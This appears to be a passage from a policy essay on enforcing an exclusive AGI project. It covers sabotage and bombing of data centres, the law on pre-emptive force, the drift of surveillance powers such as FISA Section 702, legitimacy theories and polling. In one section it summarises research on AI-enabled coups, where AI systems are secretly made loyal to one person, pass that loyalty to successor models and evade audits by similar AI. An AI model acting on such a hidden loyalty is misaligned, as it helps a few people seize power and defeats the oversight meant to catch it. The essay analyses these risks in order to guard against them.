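Frontier data centres are in some ways easier targets than centrifuge plants. They are large and hot, and Hendrycks and colleagues think burying them is impractical. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, but nobody has yet done the same with a frontier training cluster.

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Destroying only some of them would cause little delay. Suppose a rival needs three months for a training run. Losing 11% of its chips, the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet reached, would add 11 days. Losing 80% would extend the run to 15 months. Losing 99% would extend it to 25 years with today's methods, but if methods improved threefold a year, the rival could finish in about four years without replacing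 a single chip.

To keep a rival out for longer, the attacker would have to attack repeatedly. If each attack had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, a figure chosen only for illustration, five attacks would have a 23% chance of starting one.

Bombing also does little to stop a rival from using a model it has already trained. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and a state that expected an attack would store them in several places. Early in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a Russian cruise missile hit a government data centre, but Ukraine had already moved much of its data to cloud servers elsewhere in Europe. A rival with saved weights would still need chips to run the model or train it further, but running a few copies would take far fewer chips than the original training did.

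In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. These attacks show that states will hit commercial data centres in wartime, but not what China would do if the United States bombed one in China in peacetime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that even sabotage has mostly happened during wars, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China.

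Some Americans already want the government to plan for military strikes. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CNAS by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, lists strikes on Chinese data centres among the options for stopping China from reaching AGI first. Stokes calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French news report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. A Chinese news report, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), quotes the arms analyst William Hartung, who considers it extremely reckless to bomb data centres over what China might do with them.

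Hendrycks and Khoja compare preventive sabotage of AI with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The comparison therefore supports threats against small states that import their chips, and those are not the rivals an exclusive project has most reason to fear.

### The law on striking first

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

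Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before it is attacked. Those who defend such a right usually cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments accept force against an imminent attack, by roughly this test, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might appear years later. Israel called the Osirak raid self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously.

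A training run is not an armed attack, and it would rarely count as an imminent one under the *Caroline* test. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, so those who sabotage it are defending themselves. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. The halt agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues takes a similar position, invoking Article 51 of the UN Charter and stating that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

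Their draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" when credible evidence showed that a state or group was developing superintelligence, or was about to. These could include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and air strikes. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to:

- use no more force than necessary and limit harm to civilians where practical;
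- publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it would stop;
- stop once the threat had gone, without annexing territory or changing the government.

Other members would promise not to retaliate. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would review each action afterwards and could call for sanctions if it found the action unjustified.

These limits are stricter than any governments observed in Iraq or Iran, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it. A non-member could therefore lawfully defend itself if it was bombed. The review would also take place after the bombing, and the attacker might sit on the council conducting it.

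The draft at least binds every member equally, whereas the enforcers of an exclusive project would bomb other countries for attempting what their own project was doing. If trying to build superintelligence counts as an attack on everyone else, the excluded states could also claim self-defence against the exclusive project.

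## Whether the enforcement apparatus could be kept within bounds

If an exclusive project kept its rivals out without starting a war, its government would still have the chip registers, inspectors and search powers it had used to exclude them. Some people expect that any government would use these powers for other purposes and never give them up. Others reply that democracies have often given up emergency powers. American history offers evidence for both views, sometimes from the same month.

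### Drift and restraint after 1945

During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship employed more than 10,000 people, mostly to open overseas mail. It stopped work in August 1945, within a day or so of the news of Japan's surrender. That same month, Army intelligence officers asked the three main telegraph companies to keep handing over international telegrams, as they had during the war. The companies agreed, and the arrangement lasted until 1975. The National Security Agency (NSA) took it over and eventually searched the telegrams for those of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Hardly anyone knew about this arrangement, whereas the censors had a public job tied to the war, so everybody knew when it was over.

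*Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate committee under Frank Church, described decades of spying on citizens. It found that agencies had investigated many Americans whom nobody suspected of a crime, and had regularly collected information about people's private lives and politics that was none of the government's business. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for over 25 years to see whether communists controlled it, although a report in the first year said that it tended to avoid communists. Inspectors looking for hidden chips could investigate a company or campaign group that they had never managed to clear for just as long.

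The economic historian Robert Higgs thinks crises enlarge government like a ratchet. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) argues that opportunists inside and outside government use an emergency to obtain new agencies, laws and court rulings, some of which outlast it. The public also gets used to a more powerful state, which he considers the most important change. Critics object that Higgs's view of government shapes his history and that he neglects other reasons for its growth. His theory also doesn't explain why the censorship ended but the reading of telegrams continued.

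Congress restricted the intelligence agencies after the Church Committee's work. It set up permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required officials to get an order from a special court before wiretapping suspected foreign agents in the United States. In 1971 it had already repealed a law that let the president detain suspected subversives in an emergency, a power no president had used.

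### Telephone records and Section 702

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to secret files, reviewed the programme and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Ten of the board's 12 recommendations were unanimous, but its members split three to two over ending the programme.

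A federal appeals court ruled the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records unlawful in May 2015, Congress banned bulk collection a month later, and the wider power in Section 215 of the Patriot Act expired in 2020. The courts and Congress did end a surveillance programme that had achieved very little, but they acted only after a leak, and the programme ran for 14 years before it stopped.

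Section 702 of FISA is more useful and has lasted longer. Congress added it in 2008 to let agencies obtain the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* credits it with helping recover most of the ransom that hackers took from the oil company Colonial Pipeline in 2021.

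The FBI can also search the collected messages without a warrant for Americans who were in contact with a target. Between 2020 and early 2022 it made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. The people it looked for included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*.

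In 2024 Congress wrote stricter rules for the FBI's searches under the programme into law, but it also added drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may collect intelligence. Goitein (2026), a lawyer who favours reform, told Congress that the same law lets the government demand help from a far wider range of American companies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives 349,823 foreign targets for 2025, a fifth more than the year before. An enforcement apparatus that began with AI chips might grow in the same way, through openly debated additions that each seemed reasonable.

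### Emergencies in other countries

Nine out of ten national constitutions provide for emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and judged that governments had broken their constitutions in 115 of them, or 13%. Autocracies did so more often than democracies. They also found that violations were more common in emergencies over political turmoil than in those over natural disasters, and more likely where a constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. A law that let officials act against any threatening use of computing power would be open to the same abuse.

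*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk. This may be because a government under strict rules has more of them to break when it hurries. But unlawful behaviour was also more common where constitutions gave governments more freedom in an emergency, so looser rules would not obviously help.

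These studies measure whether governments broke the law, but a government can also keep emergency powers lawfully. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the police used it to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest. The emergency ended after two years, but by then parliament had written several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

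Extra powers do not reliably bring better results either. Among natural disasters between 1990 and 2011 that affected similar numbers of people, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave leaders more emergency powers. But this was true whether or not the government declared an emergency, so the powers themselves may not have caused the additional deaths.

South Korea's emergency of December 2024 lasted only a few hours. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, where lawmakers climbed over fences to get in and voted unanimously to lift it. Parliament succeeded partly because many soldiers were reluctant to act. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

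### Inspectors who kept to their remit

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors have a better record of staying within bounds than most domestic agencies. They work in more than 180 countries, and in places such as Japan and Germany they have spent about half a century doing little but accounting for nuclear material. The standard agreement limits their routine visits to agreed points and lets a state reject individual inspectors. The agency has no police, and the governments it inspects help to run it.

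The IAEA's powers have grown with the consent of the states it inspects. After inspectors learned in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden from them, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which gave them wider access but which each state could choose whether to sign. Inspectors searching American companies for chips would face fewer limits. A company, unlike a state, could not turn away an inspector it distrusted, and the police could enforce the inspection.

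### No surrender to wait for

The Office of Censorship could close because Japan surrendered. A government enforcing an AI monopoly would have no such event to wait for. Even if its project built AGI safely, the government might still fear that somebody else would build a dangerous one, and the number of possible rivals would grow every year as training got cheaper. Scher and colleagues set no end date for the halt they propose, because they don't know how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

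Officials would also struggle to show whether the searches were still necessary. If inspectors found no hidden clusters for five years, they might have deterred everyone, missed everyone or had nothing to find. An agency that wanted to survive could treat the first possibility as a reason to continue and the second as a reason to search harder. The oversight board could assess the telephone records programme by examining particular terrorism cases, but a decision not to build a cluster leaves no case to examine. The agency would also want to keep its failures secret, since rivals could learn from them what it could not detect.

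### AI in place of officials

Yoon's order failed because he needed soldiers to carry it out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that leaders with advanced AI could do without such people, in three ways:

- A head of state could openly insist on AI systems that put presidential orders first. This would be easiest in a crisis, when emergency powers allow quick deployment with little scrutiny.
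- The head of an AI project could secretly make its AI loyal to one person. That AI would then help to train the next generation with the same loyalty, until copies were working throughout the government and army.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a seizure of power.

The project's AI would be an obvious tool for enforcement, which requires reading millions of records of electricity use and chip sales. Using AI this way would make turnkey totalitarianism easier, since few human officials would be left to refuse or expose an order to look for the president's opponents.

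Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent providers, so that one developer's systems can monitor another's. An exclusive project would rule this out at the frontier, because the enforcement apparatus exists to shut down other developers. Inspectors could use older models to check the project's AI, but a weaker system might miss what a stronger one had hidden. The project's own audits would be no more reliable, since the AI doing the auditing might share any secret loyalty of the AI it audits.

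AI could also make officials easier to restrain. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders and report them to courts and legislators, as Davidson and colleagues propose. Testers could try thousands of improper orders on it before it started work, which nobody can do with a police force. But an order to search an opposition party's office for chips might look perfectly legal, and the AI would depend on its operators for the facts. Congress could require a human official to approve and lead each search, so that a person could still refuse to carry it out.

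The coup argument assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power, but they think countermeasures could make the risk very low if these are in place before AI can help with a coup.

### Seven safeguards and how politicians could defeat them

An expiry date ends a power unless legislators vote to renew it, which can give them real power over an administration they distrust. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. But the surveillance continued, because in March a court had reportedly approved it for another year, and the law keeps such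 approvals in force until they run out.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that, days before the expiry, two senior senators urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. According to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026), supporters hoped in November to revive the power through the annual defence bill, before a new Congress more likely to reform it took office. An AI law could end every search order on the day the power to issue them expires, but no Congress can stop a later one from renewing that power. An expiry date is an even weaker limit if the president alone can extend it. Presidents have renewed every year the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the American hostages in Iran, although the hostages came home in 1981.

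Separating the enforcer from the project would make it harder for the project to steal companies' methods through inspections, or for inspectors to overlook the project's own violations. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up because critics thought it was too lenient. A president can still weaken the separation by controlling both bodies. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulatory role, and the member said he was given no cause.

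With several keyholders, no single person could redirect the searches. If three of five people had to approve a new use of the database, and each independently had a 20% chance of agreeing to an abuse, the chance of approval would be about 6%. If a president appointed all five and they voted together, it would be 20%. A government might also ignore the keyholders. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more often unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because some governments skipped the vote. The keys should therefore physically unlock the data, so that officials could not use it without permission.

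Judicial warrants are meant to prevent searches based on a hunch. In the earlier example of 20,000 data centres, only about one in 85 of the sites the test flagged had a hidden cluster, so a careful judge would ask for more evidence. Congress could avoid that scrutiny by letting a court approve a whole programme of searches, as it did with Section 702, where the court usually hears only the government. Foreigners might get no protection, since the warrant that reformers want for Section 702 would cover only searches for Americans.

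Published counts let outsiders notice when searches multiply. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. But Goitein warns that the FBI failed to record all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. Outsiders also can't tell much from a total about why the FBI searched. Of the 3.4 million searches the FBI made in 2021, up to 1.9 million concerned possible victims of a single Russian hacking campaign. An AI inspectorate should therefore publish the reasons for its searches and how many searches found forbidden training.

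Compensation gives officials a reason not to close or search a business carelessly, but only if their agency has to pay. Court awards against the American government usually come from a general Treasury fund, so the agency at fault may lose nothing. People who never learn of a secret search cannot claim compensation, and politicians can delay payment for decades. The government interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, but Congress did not approve payments of $20,000 to each survivor until 1988.

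Outside auditors can find out whether secret searches achieve anything, as the oversight board did with the telephone records. But they depend on whoever appoints them. In January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it with too few to start new investigations. Auditors from allied governments would be harder to dismiss, though a president could still refuse them access.

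## Whether enforcement threatens legitimacy more than the project itself

Critics of the project ask who should control AGI, while critics of its enforcement ask what anyone may do to people who never agreed to the rules. A good answer to one question may not settle the other. Warrants and auditors could keep the inspectors honest while one person still controlled the AGI, and a project that answered to many governments could still send out inspectors who ruined innocent businesses.

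### A good project with bad enforcement, and the reverse

Even if MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI worked exactly as he designed it, its members could embargo a poor country until its economy collapsed, or bomb a data centre in a country that refused to stop. Nine democracies would share most of the votes, and no government could unlock the weights alone. But two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders could approve an embargo or a bombing, and the people harmed would have no vote.

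A badly governed project may need little enforcement. If a private company pulled so far ahead that nobody could catch up, it would have little reason to shut down its rivals. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought expects such a company's AI to obey either the chief executive or the company's usual governing bodies. A chief executive with that much power might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would in effect run a world government.

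Bad governance can also make enforcement harsher. Excluded states that expect the project to rule them eventually have more reason to attack it or steal its weights, so the project would need more inspectors and threats. Forethought therefore recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

It doesn't recommend giving all of them votes. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is a reasonable way to estimate how many different moral views would shape the future, but it doesn't address the objection of an outsider whose laboratory the coalition has closed.

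Whether enforcement or the project itself is the greater threat depends mostly on how far the monopoly extends and how long it lasts. To enforce a two-year national monopoly, a government might close a handful of companies under a statute and pay their owners. This would coerce few people, so the greater danger would come from whoever ran the project. Enforcers of a ten-year worldwide monopoly would have to look for computing clusters small enough to fit in a house and put pressure on states with nuclear weapons. Their actions could easily do more damage than the project, even if the project were well run.

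### Whether outsiders have to consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) quotes John Locke's view that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. By that test, an exclusive project has no authority over anyone who refuses consent. But David Hume objected that states often began in violence, so many of them would fail the test too. None of the four accounts below requires everyone's consent, though they differ on what should replace it.

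Joseph Raz argues that an authority is justified if obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Its orders then replace some of those reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. This could justify a common limit on training, because every developer has a strong reason not to cause a catastrophe, but none can tell from its own data centre what risks the others are taking.

It is harder to justify closing a careful company while the project continues. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, and a company whose safety work matched the project's could make a similar claim. The government could reply that experts need a common rule because they disagree about which steps are safe, but a common rule would bind the project as well.

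Raz also denies that an authority is legitimate on matters that people should decide for themselves, even if they would decide worse. A country might argue that whether to let AGI transform its society is such a matter. He also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this requirement in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but if Raz is right, a project would have no legitimate authority over people from whom it hid its safety record.

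*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz, 2003) argues that Raz's test does not correctly identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. A brilliant dictator might pass the test where an ordinary elected government would fail. This objection is especially serious for AGI because a project with an AI wiser than any human could pass the test on almost every subject.

For the philosopher Bernard Williams, the first political question is how to secure order, safety and trust. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) argues that a state that answers this question by terrorising people has become part of the problem. The state must therefore justify its authority to each person over whom it claims it. The justification doesn't require that person's consent, but successful domination doesn't count as one.

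Williams thinks a ruler owes this justification whenever it coerces people and also claims that they would be wrong to fight back. The Spartans made no such claim over the Helots, the people they enslaved, and at one time declared war on them afresh whenever new officials took office, so Helots who revolted were simply fighting back. An exclusive project that bombed a foreign data centre would face the same choice. It could call retaliation a crime and owe the people it had bombed a justification, or it could treat them as enemies and have no grounds for complaint if they retaliated.

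The justification would be hard to write, because the project would be forbidding others to attempt what it was attempting. It would have to explain why the work was safer if the project did it and what the excluded people would get in return. Williams also gives no weight to acceptance produced by the coercion. If a government endorsed the project after an embargo had wrecked its economy, the endorsement would be very weak evidence that the project was legitimate.

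Critics claim that Williams's test, which he presents as political, relies on hidden moral assumptions. *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall, 2015) defends him. The dispute has some practical importance here because Beijing is unlikely to accept a test that depends on Western liberal morality.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) don't need every state's consent. Requiring it would give tyrannies a veto, and a government with no right to rule its own people can't pass that right on to an institution. But they presume an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. Even that consent is not enough, partly because weak democracies have little real choice. A small country that stayed out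 of the WTO would suffer badly, and one that stayed out of an AGI project might suffer more. On this view, China's refusal would not by itself make the project illegitimate, but refusals by several democracies outside the founding group, such as France and Brazil, would count heavily against it.

Buchanan and Keohane add three criteria:

- The institution must not persist in serious injustice, which at a minimum means respecting people's rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence.
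- No feasible alternative that meets the same moral minimum should offer significantly greater benefits.
- The institution's conduct must roughly match its own procedures and goals.

Their example of failure on the last point is the sanctions on Iraq. The United Nations let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. An embargo on AI chips with exceptions for hospitals and universities would create similar opportunities for corruption.

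They allow that an institution might be legitimate despite failing one or two of these criteria, but only if the situation without it would be "sufficiently grim", no acceptable alternative is available, and the institution has the means and the will to improve. People who expect extinction will think an exclusive project qualifies, but they would first have to rule out both licensing and a halt.

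Secrecy would also count against the project. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it keeps refusing outsiders the information they need to judge it, and they compare it to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The project would have good reasons to hide its weights and some of its methods, but not the number of searches and shutdowns it had carried out.

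Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for bodies that generally don't use force. They contrast it with a more demanding idea of legitimacy, usually applied to states, which includes a right to coerce people and to keep others from operating in the same domain. An exclusive project would claim both rights, so it should have to meet at least their standard.

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept authority, which is a separate question from whether they should. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. Those who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Respondents' views of the authorities depended more on how fairly the police and courts had treated them than on whether they had got what they wanted.

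It is less certain that fair treatment causes the obedience. In a randomised trial in Queensland, drivers thought better of the police after officers followed a fair and courteous script at roadside breath tests. In a similar trial in Scotland, this approach left drivers less satisfied than the usual treatment did.

If Tyler is right, hearings and clear explanations would make a chip register work better. Suppose 10,000 businesses own clusters above the limit, and fair treatment raises the share who register from 90% to 98%. Inspectors would have 200 unregistered owners to find instead of 1,000. But Tyler studied people dealing with their own city's police and courts, and fair treatment is unlikely to persuade a rival government to give up AGI. People can also accept a rule because the procedure is fair, even if nobody had the right to make that rule.

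| Measure | Raz | Williams | Buchanan and Keohane | Tyler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Probably justified, since no owner can judge the total risk alone | Easy to justify to owners | Acceptable if rights-respecting democracies agree | Works better if officials explain it |
| Closing a careful company | Doubtful if the project is no safer | The government must explain why one developer may continue | Doubtful if licensing would work as well | A hearing and an appeal help |
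| Searching small firms and homes | Weak where the risk from each owner is tiny | Hard to justify to people searched again and again | Needs strict protection of basic rights | Repeated false alarms use up goodwill |
| Bombing a foreign data centre | Hardly applies, since a bomb gives nobody an order to follow | An act of war unless the attacker can justify it to the victims | Very hard to defend if civilians die | Likely to destroy willing cooperation |

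### Whether a race would be more authoritarian

Scher and colleagues expect readers to object that their proposed halt would enable authoritarian rule. They concede that governments could misuse its central computing facilities, its monitoring of training and its tracking of researchers. But they think authoritarian rule is a far greater risk on the present course, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the AI did what its developers wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and they might gain unrivalled economic and military power.

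A halt would keep anyone from having that power until governments had prepared for it. Scher and colleagues add that the American government already spies on its own citizens, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, so most of what they propose has precedents. These are only mildly reassuring, given how the FBI used Section 702. The comparison with a race is more persuasive, because ten people with a superintelligence could do far more harm than an inspector with a list of chips.

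However, this comparison supports a halt much better than a monopoly. A race may leave a few people in control of superintelligence, while a halt would prevent that but might let officials abuse their enforcement powers. An exclusive project carries both dangers, because it would build superintelligence, possibly under the sole command of a president, and give its government the means to suppress anyone else who tried to build it.

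Defenders of a monopoly can point out that a halt only postpones the question of control. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest that a halt might end with a globally monitored project, which someone would have to govern. A halt might also need enforcement for much longer. If, for illustration, officials had a 0.5% chance each year of using the enforcement apparatus to set up a dictatorship, the risk would be 2.5% over a five-year monopoly and 14% over a 30-year halt.

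Defenders could also try to spread control of the project far more widely than a race would, which is the aim of MacAskill's voting rules. But a race has some checks too, since competitors can expose one another. Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, also argued that the rules on a single project would be easier to abandon. Anyone who wants a monopoly therefore has to show that its governance would hold, and can't simply reuse the argument for a halt.

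### An illustrative sum

People who care only about results could try to settle the matter by adding up the risks. Let *a* be the number of percentage points by which exclusivity, compared with a race, lowers the chance of extinction. Let *b* and *c* be the points it adds to the chances of lasting despotism and of a major war. Finally, let *v* and *w* be how bad despotism and war are compared with extinction, so that 0.5 means half as bad. Exclusivity reduces the expected harm if

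*a* > *vb* + *wc*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 4, *b* is 6, *c* is 2, *v* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.3. The right-hand side is then 3 + 0.6 = 3.6, which is less than 4, so exclusivity passes. If *b* is 8 instead, the right-hand side is 4.6 and exclusivity fails. The result changes when *b* reaches 6.8, 0.8 above the assumed value, and nobody can estimate the risk of a permanent dictatorship to within a percentage point.

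The formula can also be used to separate the harm done by the project from the harm done by its enforcement. Suppose that four of the original six points of despotism risk come from the project's leaders and two from enforcement, and that all of the added risk of war comes from enforcement. The project then accounts for 2.0 of the 3.6 units of harm and enforcement for 1.6. If instead two points come from the leaders and four from enforcement, the project accounts for 1.0 and enforcement for 2.6. Two people could therefore agree on the total harm but disagree about whether the project or its enforcement is the greater threat.

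Exclusivity could pass this test and still be the wrong choice, because the formula compares it only with a race. Suppose a halt would lower the risk of extinction by three percentage points but raise the risk of despotism by three and the risk of war by two. Its net benefit would be 3 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, compared with 0.4 for exclusivity.

One reason not to let any such sum decide alone is that it adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. A slightly lower risk for billions of people could outweigh the certain deaths of everyone near a bombed data centre, even though the people killed would have had no say. Another is that the enforcer would choose the numbers. Chinese officials could do the same calculation with China as the monopolist, and each government might then conclude that it was entitled to suppress the other's project.

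More fundamentally, the sum gives people a reason to comply only if they accept the estimates. A company that thought exclusivity would lower the chance of extinction by three points would find that the benefit fell short, 3 against 3.6, and would see no reason to close. Buchanan and Keohane hold that a legitimate institution gives people reasons to comply that don't depend on agreeing with each rule. Club members who promised to follow the rules, for example, have a reason to follow even a rule they think is useless. An exclusive project would need to give companies a reason of this kind, for example by resting on a law that the excluded companies had a fair chance to oppose.

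If exclusivity lowered the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points and nothing milder would help, it would be hard to insist on following every procedure first. But an enforcer would be tempted to exaggerate such a claim, which is a reason to have somebody independent check it.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Americans are much surer that they want AI controlled than about who should control it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64% of adults said in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

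Just under half said competing with China was highly important. If these answers reflect what people would accept, a government would win more support for a monopoly by promising to keep AI under human control than by promising to beat China.

Bans are also popular, at least in some polls. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for pausing AI and banning superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. These results may be compatible, since someone could oppose superintelligence and still want better medical software. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes another poll, in which half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast. A secret project would struggle to give the public the say it wants.

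*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% of those surveyed would make AI companies hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund. That would be a large transfer of property, but it would leave the companies free to compete. So the result gives little evidence of whether people would support closing all but one of them, or sending inspectors into small businesses to look for chips.

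Polls of Americans also cannot establish consent in other countries, where most of the excluded people would live. Foreign opinion might be less of an obstacle to an autocratic project than its critics hope. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought their own country would be well governed by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, 31% thought so. Such support could make an autocratic project easier to enforce without giving it the right to rule people who objected.
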